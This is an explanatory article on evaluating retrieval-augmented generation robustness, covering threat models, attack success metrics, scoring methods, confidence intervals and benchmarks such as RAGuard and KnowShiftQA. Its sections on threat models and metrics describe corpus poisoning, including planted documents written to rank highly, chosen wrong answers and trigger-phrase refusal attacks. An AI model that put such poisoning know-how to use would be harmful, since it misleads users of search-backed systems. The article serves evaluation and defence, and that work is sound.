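# Measuring the robustness of retrieval-augmented generation: benchmarks, explanation methods and their limits

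## What is RAG robustness, and what can go wrong in the pipeline?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that a search component fetches when the user asks. The model can therefore use text that is private or newer than its training data, and the system's owner can update that text without retraining the model. But if the fetched text is false, the answer may be false too. Robustness here roughly means that the answers stay good when something goes wrong with the documents, the question or the search, but measuring it requires a more precise definition.

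### From question to answer

A RAG system has three parts. The corpus is the set of documents the system can search. The retriever ranks those documents by relevance to the question and passes the top k to the generator. The generator is the language model that writes the answer from the question and those k documents.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the design with Wikipedia as the corpus. They cut a copy from December 2018 into 21 million chunks of 100 words. An encoder, a neural network that turns text into a vector (a list of numbers), processed every chunk in advance, and a matching encoder processed each question as it came in. Because the encoders had learned from questions paired with passages that answer them, the search for relevant text became arithmetic on vectors. Tran, Dang and colleagues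 (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the two stages in a form that amounts to this:

R(q, D) = the k documents d in D with the highest sim(E(q), E(d))

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the question, D the corpus, E the encoder, F the generator, P the standing instruction that tells the generator how to answer, and y the answer. The similarity "sim" is usually the dot product of the two vectors or their cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical setting, in which the top five documents by cosine similarity go into one prompt with the question.

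Similarity measures whether a document is about the same thing as the question, not whether the document is true. A page that gives the wrong year for the end of a war is about as similar to "In what year did the war end?" as a page that gives the right one, so similarity gives the retriever no basis for ranking the correct page higher.

The generator can also draw on what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues found that their system got 11.8% of answers right on Natural Questions, a standard question set, in cases where no retrieved document contained the answer. That figure comes from a 2020 model and is out of date, but it is still true that a right answer doesn't prove the documents supplied it.

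Working systems also split documents into chunks, often re-rank the retrieved chunks with a second model, and put the ones they keep into a prompt of limited length. Any of these steps can lose the passage needed to answer the question.

### Robust to what, measured on what?

In the philosophy of science, Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that robustness is a relation, so that calling a system "robust" without saying to what leaves the claim unfinished. Their definition has four slots. The target is the thing that should stay stable, the modifier is the thing that changes, the domain is the set of changes that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, takes up the same analysis. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

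distance(T, T after setting M to m) ≤ α for every m in the domain,

where α is the tolerance. For a RAG system the target might be accuracy on 1,000 questions, the modifier the corpus, the domain the addition of at most one false document per question, and the tolerance a loss of two percentage points. The same system could pass that test and fail once there are two false documents per question. It could also hold its accuracy against false documents and lose it to misspelled questions.

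A system can be perfectly stable by answering "I don't know" to everything, so Freiesleben and Grote presuppose a model that already performs well before anything changes. *RARE* (2025), a robustness evaluation made for RAG, instead includes correctness in its definition of robustness. Under this definition, a generator that can answer a question correctly with no documents should still do so whatever the retriever returns. If it can't, it should answer correctly when given a correct document and otherwise refuse.

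This standard is sensible for an evaluator who knows the correct answers. It is much harder for the generator to follow, because the generator must rely on its memory when its memory is right and on the documents when its memory is wrong, usually without a reliable way to tell which case applies.

A single score cannot capture all of this, and it can mislead even when nobody attacks the system. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran the same 500 questions through one pipeline and varied the number of retrieved chunks. The figures below are averages over four chunk sizes, with and without re-ranking. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer after normalisation, and F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words.

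| Chunks retrieved (k) | Correct source retrieved | Answer present in prompt | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.726 | 0.699 | 0.455 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.481 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.807 | 0.778 | 0.408 | 0.474 |
| 5 | 0.834 | 0.796 | 0.367 | 0.426 |

Retrieval improves with every added chunk, but the answers improve only once and then get worse. Choosing k from the retrieval column alone would lead to k = 5, the setting with the worst answers. Subtracting exact match from the column before it gives the minimum share of questions for which the prompt contained the answer but the generator did not reproduce it exactly. This minimum was 24% at k = 2 and 43% at k = 5.

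Some of the fall is probably due to Muthyam's generator, FLAN-T5-base, which is small and old. Its input limit is 512 tokens (word pieces), and the average input at k = 5 was 470, so truncation may explain part of the fall. A current model with a long context window might not show it at all. Still, nobody could have noticed the problem without recording both stages.

### Where a wrong answer can start

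The simplest cause of failure is a missing document. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, sort errors into sixteen types by pipeline stage, with examples from a system they built. In one example, the question was about the financing of two companies, but every top-ranked chunk was about the same one. Answers can also be lost before the search, when documents are cut into chunks. When Muthyam used chunks of 80 tokens and discarded very short leftovers, the answers to 23 of the 500 questions were lost; with chunks of 140 tokens, only three were. Sometimes the corpus never contained the answer, and the right response is to refuse. When Leung and colleagues' system was asked how much a firm had raised in December 2018, it replied that the firm had raised nothing, even though the documents mentioned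 2018 but did not mention fundraising.

An irrelevant document causes errors in a different way, by supplying a detail that the generator turns into an answer. Another question in the same collection asked which stock exchange a retailer traded on. No document contained the answer, but several highly ranked ones mentioned New York, and the system answered "The New York Stock Exchange".

A retrieved document can also be relevant but wrong. Its writer may have made an honest mistake, or the facts may have changed since it was written. Freiesleben and Grote give an example from medical prediction that also applies here. Dry cough and loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020 but much less typical by the end of 2022. A document that lists them as the main signs was once a good source, and its vector has not changed since. Leung and colleagues deliberately exclude corpus faults and attacks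 from their sixteen error types, so a system could avoid every error on their list and still repeat an outdated page.

A knowledge conflict arises when retrieved documents contradict each other or when a document contradicts what the generator learned in training. A conflict becomes a failure only when the generator relies on the wrong source. No fixed rule for choosing a source, such as trusting the documents or trusting the majority, is right every time.

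Attackers can add documents to the corpus to change the system's answers, a practice known as poisoning. A planted document can contain the same sentence as an honest mistake, but the attacker picks the question and the wrong answer, then writes the document to rank highly for that question. Honest errors occur wherever someone happens to make them, so a system's performance on random errors is weak evidence of how it will handle deliberate ones.

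Changes to the question can also affect the answer. Tran and colleagues cite work in which small edits to a question's wording or symbols shifted retrieval enough to spoil the answer. Rewording need not be hostile or harmful, though. Zhang and colleagues found that poisoning worked less well against a conversational system that rewrites each question based on the dialogue so far. They attribute this to the rewriting, because the attacker had written the planted documents for the original wording.

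Finally, the generator can misread good evidence. One of Leung and colleagues' questions asked for the sentences of two defendants in separate cases. The system merged the two judgments and reported one man's right of appeal in place of his five-year sentence. *TaSR-RAG* (2026), which describes a system that reasons over structured facts, includes a manual check of errors in cases where the right evidence was already in the retrieved pool. Of these errors, 64.5% arose after retrieval and re-ranking. Because the check left out cases where retrieval missed the evidence, it doesn't show that most RAG errors are the generator's fault.

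In practice, one failure often leads to another. If a document is split badly, the retriever can miss the relevant chunk and return an irrelevant one, and the generator then makes up the missing information. Leung and colleagues therefore allow a wrong answer to have several error labels.

### Threat models

When someone causes a failure on purpose, a robustness score means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to change.

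Poisoning researchers mostly agree that the attacker can add documents but cannot touch the retriever or the generator. Tran and colleagues describe a realistic attacker as "insert-only", unable to read or delete existing documents. Assuming that an attacker can add documents is modest for a corpus built from public pages, since anyone can edit Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues also rule out changes to the user's question, which they class as a different kind of attack.

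Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary much more, and so does the vocabulary. Tran and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who can send questions to the retriever and see the ranking it returns, while Zhang and colleagues use it for one who cannot query the retriever at all. A "white-box" attacker knows the model's parameters and may modify them in Tran and colleagues' definition, but can only read the retriever's parameters in Zhang and colleagues'. Two papers that both report white-box results may therefore have tested attackers with quite different abilities.

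It also matters whether the attacker knows the questions in advance. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks on a fixed, known list of questions or records from attacks with a broader aim, such as steering the answers to any question users may later ask about a company, or extracting unknown records in bulk. In the survey, 31 of the 64 attack papers had the broader aim, but only one of the 15 evaluation papers focused on it. Published evaluations therefore mostly cover attackers who have seen the questions.

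As for what the attacker wants, Zhang and colleagues define three goals, and poisoning benchmarks score against them:

- A chosen wrong answer. The attacker fixes a target answer for each selected question. In their illustration, the system names Tim Cook as the chief executive of OpenAI.
- A refusal. The system replies "I don't know" to selected questions that it would otherwise have answered.
- A refusal on a trigger. The system refuses any question that contains a certain phrase, such as a company's name, and works normally the rest of the time. A tester who never happens to use the phrase will find nothing wrong.

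The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked questions on which the system does what the attacker wanted, so it counts different events under different goals. Refusals are hard to score because the same answer can be correct or a sign of a successful attack. *RARE* defines "I don't know" as the correct output when the system has neither the knowledge nor the evidence, but under a refusal attack that answer is a success for the attacker. The scorer therefore has to know whether the system could have answered.

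### Counting failures and explaining one

Benchmarks run many questions under a stated change and report how often the system fails. Explanation methods are used to find out why a particular failure happened. They take a single answer and assign responsibility for it to documents, passages or components.

Suppose a user asks what year a bridge opened, and the true answer is 1932. The retriever returns five documents. A, B and C give 1932, while D and E falsely give 1923. The generator gives the false answer if and only if at least one false document is present. So it answers 1923, even though most of the documents give 1932.

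A benchmark records one failure. The same output counts towards the ASR if an attacker planted D and E with 1923 as the target answer, but as an ordinary error if D and E both copied an old misprint.

The tally doesn't show whether D, E or both together produced the answer, or which component to repair. By Muthyam's retrieval measure, the retriever succeeded because a correct source was among the five documents. But it also retrieved two false ones, and the generator followed those two over the other three. In this invented case, we can check any proposed explanation against the stated rule. With a real system, nobody has the rule. A faithful explanation has to name what caused the answer, and a document's agreement with the answer isn't enough to establish that, since D and E agree with it equally well and a real generator might have learned 1923 in training.

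## How are attack success and degradation calculated?

Suppose a tester picks 100 questions, chooses a wrong target answer for each, and adds one planted document per question to the corpus. Before the attack, the system answers 80 questions correctly, and 4 of its wrong answers already match the target. After the attack, the retriever fetches the planted document for 60 questions. The system now gives the target answer to 46 questions, including 44 of those 60, and answers 40 correctly. Of the 80 questions it answered correctly before, 38 now get the target answer.

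These numbers are invented, but the problem they raise is real: the run has at least four defensible attack success rates.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Target answers among all attacked questions | 46 / 100 | 46% |
| Target answers among questions where the planted document was retrieved | 44 / 60 | 73% |
| Increase in target answers over the unattacked system | 46 − 4 | 42 points |
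| Once-correct answers that now match the target | 38 / 80 | 47.5% |

The 46% follows the definition that Zhang and colleagues use. For N attacked questions,

ASR = (number of questions whose answer matches the target) / N.

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the same denominator in *GuardRAG*, a paper on a defence that filters retrieved documents. They state explicitly that a question counts even if the retriever never fetched a planted document for it.

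The 73% leaves those questions out, so it mostly measures how often the generator gives the target answer once a planted document is in the prompt. The planted document reached the prompt for 60 of the 100 questions, and the target answer followed in 73% of those, which gives 44 answers. The other 2 target answers come from the 40 questions with no planted document in the prompt, and the attack probably didn't cause them. If a filter cut the number of exposed questions from 60 to 15 and changed nothing else, the ASR over all questions would fall to about 15%, while the rate among exposed questions would stay at 73%. A paper that reported only the 73% would show no benefit from the filter, even though it had reduced the number of exposed questions by three quarters.

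The 42-point figure subtracts the target answers that the system gave without the attack. Zhang and colleagues instead filter the questions before attacking. They run the unattacked system on 500 questions, discard every question that already gets the target answer, and sample 100 from the rest. In the invented run, this filter would leave 96 questions. If the 4 discarded questions still got the target answer under attack, the ASR for the remaining questions would be 42/96, or 44%.

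How much this matters depends on the question type. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so every ordinary error matches the target. Refusal attacks have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a trigger phrase to a question often made even the unattacked system reply "I don't know". They had to select separate questions for each type of attack, so their ASRs for different types come from different questions.

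The 47.5% is the closest of the four to a measure of harm, because it counts only answers that the attack made wrong. Calculating it requires the result for each question before and after the attack; totals aren't enough. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, accuracy fell from 82% to 27% and the ASR was 62%. Assuming that no answer counted as both correct and the target, those totals could mean that, per 100 questions, the attack turned anywhere from 44 to 62 of the 82 originally correct answers into the target, which is 54% to 76% of them.

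### Scoring the retriever

Several scores describe whether the planted documents were retrieved. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) uses Poison@k, which records whether at least one planted document is among the top k. In the invented run it averages 60%. For a fixed ranking, increasing k never lowers this score, since a document in the top two is also in the top five. The paper also records the planted document's rank and its score margin, which is the similarity score of the best planted document minus that of the highest-ranked clean one.

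Zhang and colleagues use precision, recall and F1, which they calculate for each question and then average:

precision = planted documents retrieved / k

recall = planted documents retrieved / planted documents added for that question

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

High precision, recall and F1 here mean that the attack is succeeding, not that the retriever is working well. All three also depend on how many documents the attacker planted. With k = 5 and one planted document, a question for which the retriever fetches that document has precision 0.2, recall 1 and F1 0.33. Averaged over all 100 invented questions, precision is 0.12, recall 0.60 and F1 0.20. An attacker who planted five documents per question and got all of them retrieved every time would score 1.00 on all three. F1 is therefore a poor way to compare an attack that uses one document with one that uses five.

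A high F1 doesn't guarantee that an attack succeeds either. In the test where the ASR was 62%, F1 was 0.96. The planted documents were almost always in the prompt, but more than a third of the time the generator didn't give the target answer.

Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRAG*, a Chinese-language security benchmark, combine good and bad retrieval into one number, which they call retrieval accuracy:

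RA = (recall of gold documents + 1 − recall of attack documents) / 2

A retriever that returns everything has a recall of 1 for both kinds, so RA = (1 + 1 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A retriever that returns nothing has a recall of 0 for both, and RA = (0 + 1 − 0)/2 = 0.5 again. Rearranging the formula shows why:

RA = 0.5 + (recall of gold − recall of attack) / 2

The score depends only on the difference between the two recalls. A score of 0.5 means the retriever retrieves gold and attack documents at the same rate, and a lower score means it retrieves attack documents at a higher rate.

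The formula can also give quite different retrievers the same score. One that finds every gold document and 40% of the attack documents scores 0.8, and so does one that finds 60% of the gold documents and no attack documents. I would not expect those two to be equally safe with a generator that is easily misled. Irrelevant documents affect the score only by taking up places in the top k. A small k can also limit the score. Liang and colleagues collected eight gold passages per question, but in most of their tasks the default retriever passes on only two. If recall counts all eight, it can't exceed 0.25, and RA can't exceed 0.625 however good the retriever is.

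### End-to-end tests and forced exposure

An end-to-end test adds planted documents to the corpus and runs the whole system, while a forced-exposure test puts them straight into the prompt. The clearest example is *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026). "Sybil" means that one attacker poses as several independent sources, and "polymorphic" means that the planted documents make the same false claim in different words. In the benchmark's forced-exposure condition, the generator always receives ten documents: six planted, two gold and two fillers.

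Because the mix is fixed, differences between generators can't come from the retriever. But the result doesn't show how often a real retriever would produce such a prompt. Lee and Kim state that the condition measures how generators resolve conflicts, not how well an attack works on a deployed system.

Forced exposure also differs slightly from the 73% in the invented run. The 73% is calculated only over questions for which the retriever fetched the planted document, and those questions may be unusual. Forced exposure covers every question, with the same number of planted documents each time.

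Lee and Kim also have a condition called "attack", which is only partly end-to-end. The planted documents join the list of candidates just before re-ranking, so they skip the first search through 21 million passages. They still go through the re-ranking, after which about four of the six were in the top ten on average. Liang and colleagues also let the tester insert attack texts at different stages, and found that texts inserted later did more damage. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the attack texts were inserted.

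Greater exposure does not always produce more target answers, and ASR alone can understate its effect. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, moving from the "attack" condition to forced exposure raised the ASR only from 21.7% to 22.2%, while accuracy fell from 27.3% to 13.9% and refusals rose from 21.5% to 42.8%.

### Accuracy drop, refusals and other wrong answers

The usual measure of degradation is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy before the attack minus accuracy after it. In the invented run it is 80 − 40 = 40 points, or half of the original accuracy. Papers sometimes report the drop in points and sometimes as a proportion of the original accuracy, and the two are easy to confuse. The refusal rate is the share of all questions that the system declines to answer.

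After the invented attack, 46 answers match the target and 40 are correct, which leaves 14 that are neither. They could all be refusals, or all be wrong answers that nobody planned. ASR and accuracy can't distinguish these cases, so Lee and Kim sort every answer into exactly one of four groups: correct, target, refusal or other wrong answer. In their "attack" condition, refusals and other wrong answers together made up 47% to 66% of the output. The forced-exposure results for two open-weight generators show what this adds:

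| Generator | Correct | Target | Refusal | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.9% | 21.2% | 36.0% | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18.4% | 21.0% | 19.5% | 41.0% |

ASR and accuracy don't distinguish between these systems, although a refusal is usually less harmful to a user than a confident wrong answer. Part of the gap is an artefact, however, because GPT-OSS-120B reached its output limit on 14% to 23% of these questions and the scorer counted the cut-off answers as other wrong answers.

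Lee and Kim also track how initially correct answers change. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-72B answered correctly without planted documents, it gave the target answer to 26% under forced exposure, refused to answer 31%, gave other wrong answers to 12% and still answered 30% correctly.

The accuracy drop is a net figure, so it understates how many correct answers the system lost in the test. Accuracy fell 27.8 points, from 46.7% to 18.9%, but losing about 70% of the originally correct answers would by itself have lowered it by about 32.5 points. The difference means that the system went from wrong to right on nearly 5% of questions, probably because forced exposure supplies two gold documents that ordinary retrieval sometimes misses.

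The ASR can also overstate harm. In the "attack" condition, target answers rose by 13.5 to 20.9 points while accuracy fell by only 8.5 to 15.5 points, and refusals became rarer. So some of the target answers must have come from questions that the system wasn't answering correctly without the attack. Replacing a refusal with a false answer is still bad, but it doesn't reduce accuracy.

ASR and accuracy can rank two attacks in opposite orders. On 500 questions, Lee and Kim compared six differently worded planted documents with six near-identical copies, again under forced exposure. The varied documents produced the target answer 22.8% of the time and the copies only 4.0%, but accuracy was lower with the copies (16.4%) than with the varied documents (19.2%). The copies mostly caused refusals and wrong answers other than the target, so an evaluator who looked only at ASR would have called them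 nearly harmless. Lee and Kim tested only one generator and one fixed mix of documents, so the size of the gap may differ in other settings.

### Deciding whether an answer matches

Calculating any of these rates requires deciding which answers are correct and which match the target. The simplest method is substring matching. Jiao and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer contains the target phrase, and an answer as accurate if it contains the correct phrase.

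If the bridge opened in 1932 and the target answer is 1923, a system might reply, "The bridge opened in 1932, not 1923 as one source claims." This is an excellent answer, but substring matching counts it as both correct and a successful attack because it contains both dates.

Jiao and colleagues' figures show that such overlaps are common. One attack on Llama-2-13B with no defence had an ASR of 87% on MS MARCO, a set of web-search questions, while accuracy was 23%. These add up to 110%, so at least 10% of the answers contained both phrases. In another test, GPT-5 with their defence had an ASR of 13% and an accuracy of 99%, so at least 12 of those 13 points must come from answers that also contained the correct phrase. Some of these answers may reject the target phrase, and others may give both without choosing. The totals don't distinguish the two cases, but an ASR of 13% is misleading in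 either.

Substring matching can also miss a real success if the system paraphrases the target. Very short targets can cause false matches. For example, "no" is a substring of "I don't know", so a simple substring scorer would record a refusal as the answer "no".

Exact matching avoids some of this but rejects good answers that contain extra words. Lee and Kim's official scorer normalises the answer and compares it with lists of accepted names. If an answer contains both the correct and the target name, the scorer flags it and goes by whichever comes first, so it would presumably count "not 1923 but 1932" as a target answer if the target were 1923. A more lenient substring version raised accuracy by 4.6 to 13.4 points, but changed their comparisons of the same questions before and after the attack by at most 2 points. The choice of scorer therefore affects the level of a score much more than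 the change, at least in this benchmark.

A judge model is a language model used to judge whether an answer means the same as the correct or target answer. In principle, it can classify "not 1923" as a rejection of 1923. Zhang and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini, which is also their default generator and the model they used to write the target answers. They don't report checking its verdicts against human raters, so its error rate is unknown.

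Liang and colleagues use multiple choice, which suits long answers that contain many facts. They write true and false statements about the topic, and a judge model marks each one as correct or incorrect using only the system's answer. Suppose there are two true and two false statements, and the answer repeats one of the false ones. The judge then marks three statements as correct and one as incorrect. For the "correct" label, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.80. For the "incorrect" label, precision is 1 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.67. The final score is the average, 0.73. This score gives partial credit, whereas an ASR would count the answer as either a success or a failure for the attack. Leaving facts out can also lower the score, so a low score doesn't show that the answer contained anything false.

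Liang and colleagues report that their automatic multiple-choice scores have 90% to 99% consistency with human judgement. For their ASR, which looks for attack keywords in the answer, consistency is 96% to 100%. These figures are not corrected for agreement by chance, and that correction can lower them drastically.

Lee and Kim provide a good example. They used a language model to sort other wrong answers from the unattacked system into real errors, scoring artefacts and faults in the dataset. One of them then labelled 250 cases without seeing the model's labels, and the two agreed on 82.8%. But most cases were real errors, so two raters with these habits would agree on 76.7% by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the raters covered:

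kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.828 − 0.767) / (1 − 0.767) = 0.26

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The human judged 84.4% of the cases to be real errors, so labelling every case a real error would have matched the human's judgements slightly more often than the model did. The human also attributed 15.2% of cases to scoring artefacts, compared with the model's 3.2%. Exact-match scoring apparently marked a fair number of correct answers as wrong.

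### Sampling error

Many poisoning tests use only 100 questions, and a different 100 would give a different result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty for a proportion. With observed proportion p, n questions and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For an ASR of 62% on 100 questions, this gives an interval of about 52% to 71%. Restricting the rate to questions where the planted document was retrieved widens the interval, because fewer questions remain. The 73% in the invented run is based on 60 questions and has an interval of 61% to 83%.

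Zhang and colleagues ran each test five times and reported the average, omitting the variance because it was small. Jiao and colleagues averaged three runs. Repetition shows how much the generator's randomness affects the results, but every run uses the same questions. If those 100 questions happen to be easy to attack, they are easy in all five runs. Treating five runs as 500 separate questions would wrongly narrow the interval to 58% to 66%.

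Small differences in success rate between attacks therefore mean little. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the attack that succeeded on 62% of questions reached 64% when it was given access to the retriever's parameters. The net difference was two questions, far too few to show that the access helped.

Comparing two attacks question by question usually gives a more precise answer than comparing their separate intervals, because each question's difficulty affects both attacks. Lee and Kim use a paired bootstrap, redrawing the questions at random 5,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference each time. The 18.8-point gap in ASR between varied documents and copies has a 95% interval of 15.4 to 22.4 points, so chance in the choice of questions is not a plausible explanation.

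The interval also matters for very good results. Jiao and colleagues report an ASR of 0% for several combinations of generator and attack, each on 100 questions. The upper Wilson limit for 0 out of 100 is 3.7%, so the true rate could still be as high as one success in 27 attacked questions.

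## Which benchmarks test ordinary errors in the documents?

Eight benchmarks are relevant to document errors that arise without any attacker, and they get their faulty material in quite different ways.

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGuard, a dataset of real Reddit posts about political claims. A defence for RAG systems has the same name. *KnowShiftQA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) rewrites facts in school textbooks, and *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tests models on documents that contradict what the models would answer from memory. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty as well as accuracy. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) presents the newest benchmark and describes three earlier ones: RGB (Chen, Lin and colleagues), NoMIRACL (Thakur and colleagues) and QE-RAG (Kepu Zhang and colleagues).

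| Benchmark | What changes | Data and size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | Relevance and truth of the documents | Questions testing four abilities | A result for each ability |
| NoMIRACL | Retrieved documents are irrelevant | Questions in 18 languages | Hallucination |
| ClashEval | Documents contradict the model, to varying degrees | Questions on which the document or the model's own answer is right | Share of answers from the document, from memory or from neither |
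| RAGuard | Nothing; the misleading posts are real | 2,648 political claims, 16,331 Reddit posts | Accuracy of true/false verdicts |
| KnowShiftQA | Facts in textbook passages | 3,005 multiple-choice questions, 2,205 passages | Accuracy against the altered textbook |
| QE-RAG | The question, not the documents | Entry errors of several types at several rates | Performance under faulty questions |
| URAG | Irrelevant documents join the retrieved ones in some tests | 8,249 multiple-choice questions from eight datasets | Accuracy and number of options the system can't rule out |
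| RAGStress | Facts, numbers, filler or contradictions in the documents | 700 multiple-choice questions, 182,546 documents | Accuracy |

RGB is mainly of historical interest because the models it tested are long out of date, but its division of the problem into four abilities is still useful. Noise robustness means answering correctly despite irrelevant documents, and negative rejection means refusing when no document contains the answer. Information integration means combining facts from several documents. Counterfactual robustness means coping with documents that contain false statements. NoMIRACL concentrates on searches that return nothing relevant, and most of the other benchmarks concentrate on false statements.

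### Misleading posts from Reddit

Zeng and colleagues started with statements by US presidential candidates from 2000 to 2024 that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. They reduced the six-point rating scale to true and false and dropped the ratings in between. They then had GPT-4 write search keywords for each statement and collected the top ten posts from a Google search limited to Reddit.

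The labelling method matters most for interpreting the results. Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the claim from one post at a time. They labelled a post "supporting" if GPT-4 reached the right verdict, "misleading" if it reached the wrong one, and "unrelated" if it considered the post irrelevant. About 16% of the posts are supporting, 11% misleading and 73% unrelated.

They tested eight generators, of which the table shows five. In the last column, the generator receives only posts with the "misleading" label.

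| Generator | No documents | One retrieved | Five retrieved | Misleading only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

All eight models did worse with retrieved posts than with none, even though the prompt warned that the context might be unrelated or wrong. Most of the drops were modest. One retrieved post lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 4.8 points, and five lowered it by 0.5 to 12.2. With 2,648 claims, each accuracy figure has a 95% interval of roughly two points either way, so o4-mini's drops could be due to chance, but it would be harder to explain the drops across all eight models that way.

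But this result comes from one particular corpus. Only 36% of the claims have at least one supporting post, so for most claims retrieval could help little and could still make the output worse. The benchmark shows that retrieving Reddit posts is a poor way to check political claims, which is a real risk for a system that searches the open web, but it doesn't show that RAG makes a generator worse when the corpus is good.

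The last column is harder to interpret. Averaged over all eight generators, accuracy falls from 65% with no documents to 36% with misleading ones, which is worse than a coin toss. However, a post counts as misleading only if GPT-4 answered wrongly after reading it, so low scores from similar models are partly a result of the labelling. A post could also get this label even if GPT-4 would have got the claim wrong without it. The 788 claims that have a misleading post may be harder than the rest, so a fairer baseline would be accuracy without documents on those claims alone.

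Zeng and colleagues checked whether other models agreed with GPT-4's labels. On supporting and misleading posts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with GPT-4 at a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 and Gemini 1.5 Flash at 0.65. This is decent evidence that the posts mislead language models in general, or at least those from that period. It can't show that a post is misleading in the ordinary sense, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

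Their scoring also counts any reply other than a clear verdict as wrong, so a generator that responds to an irrelevant post with "I can't tell" gets the same score as one that accepts a falsehood.

Two smaller experiments provide weak evidence at best. Corrective RAG, a method that grades the retrieved documents and searches the web when they look poor, scored 37.2% with Llama 2, compared with 50.6% for Llama 2 alone. There is no score for Llama 2 reading the same posts without this method, so we can't tell whether the method helped, hurt or had no effect. In a human study of 64 claims, two people with basic political knowledge improved when they saw the posts, while two experts stayed about the same. Four people are too few for a general comparison between humans and models.

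### Rewritten textbooks

The false statements in KnowShiftQA are deliberate, and a model must repeat them to score well. The benchmark's premise is that a school's textbook may differ from what a model learned in training, because facts, teaching methods or regional content have changed, and that the school wants answers that match its textbook.

Such discrepancies are rare and scattered in real books, so Zheng and colleagues created them. They took passages from open textbooks in physics, chemistry, biology, geography and history, and wrote a factual question about each. They picked a plausible wrong answer, substituted it for the right one throughout the passage, and adjusted the surrounding text to fit. In one passage, they changed the description of halophiles from "salt-loving" to "pressure-loving" organisms and moved their home from the Great Salt Lake and the Dead Sea to the Mariana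 Trench. The correct choice is now "High Pressure Environments", and "High Salt Environments" remains as a wrong option.

The alterations lowered the accuracy of four complete RAG systems by 22 to 27 points. With GPT-4o as the generator and OpenAI's Ada-002 as the retriever, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 69.7%.

Retrieval failures seem to explain more of the errors than GPT-4o disregarding the textbook does. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the altered passage directly, it answered 87.1% of the questions correctly. Ada-002 ranked the right passage first for 79.2% of questions. Multiplying these gives 69.0%, almost exactly the observed score. The same calculation for the other three systems comes within about a point of their results.

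A simple explanation fits this result, assuming the systems passed only the top passage to the model. Before the change, GPT-4o could still answer correctly from memory when the search failed. After the change, answering from memory produced the original answer, which the benchmark counts as wrong. If this explanation is right, about 17 of the 27 points come from retrieval failures that did not lower the score before the change, and many of the resulting "errors" are true statements about the world.

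The remaining loss involves the generator. Some questions need only the altered fact, while mixed questions require the generator to combine it with something learned in training. Even when given the passage, Llama3-8b scored 90.3% on the simplest questions and 49.4% on the hardest mixed ones. The best of the 16 generators, o1-preview, scored 95.1% and 78.9%. Prompting GPT-4o to find the relevant sentence before answering raised its score from 80.4% to 87.1%.

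All of these are 2024 models, so their scores are not a reliable guide to how current ones perform. A later paper, *RAG or Learning?* (2026), tests models on real-world facts that changed over time and finds that most existing methods, including plain RAG, struggle with them.

### Accuracy and uncertainty

A system's wrong answers may come with high uncertainty, which URAG tries to measure. Uncertainty is hard to measure in free text because the same answer can be worded in many ways, so Nguyen and colleagues converted eight datasets on healthcare, programming, research, maths and general text into multiple-choice questions.

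For some of the datasets, Gemini wrote plausible wrong options. Another model then checked that each question was difficult, meaning that at least one wrong option followed logically from the correct answer. But anything that follows from a true statement is also true, so some of the "wrong" options may be defensible, even though human annotators checked the results.

The uncertainty score comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers instead of one. Nguyen and colleagues set it up so that the set should contain the right answer about 90% of the time. They use roughly half of the questions for calibration. For each of these, the simpler version of the method calculates 1 minus the probability that the generator assigned to the right answer. It then finds the cut-off that about 90% of these values fall at or below. On a test question, the set includes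 every option whose value is at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.8, an option needs a probability of at least 0.2 to be included in the set. If the generator assigns 0.70, 0.22, 0.05 and 0.03 to the four options, the set contains the first two. A larger set means more uncertainty. The published score is the average set size over this version and another that adds up probabilities from the most likely option downwards.

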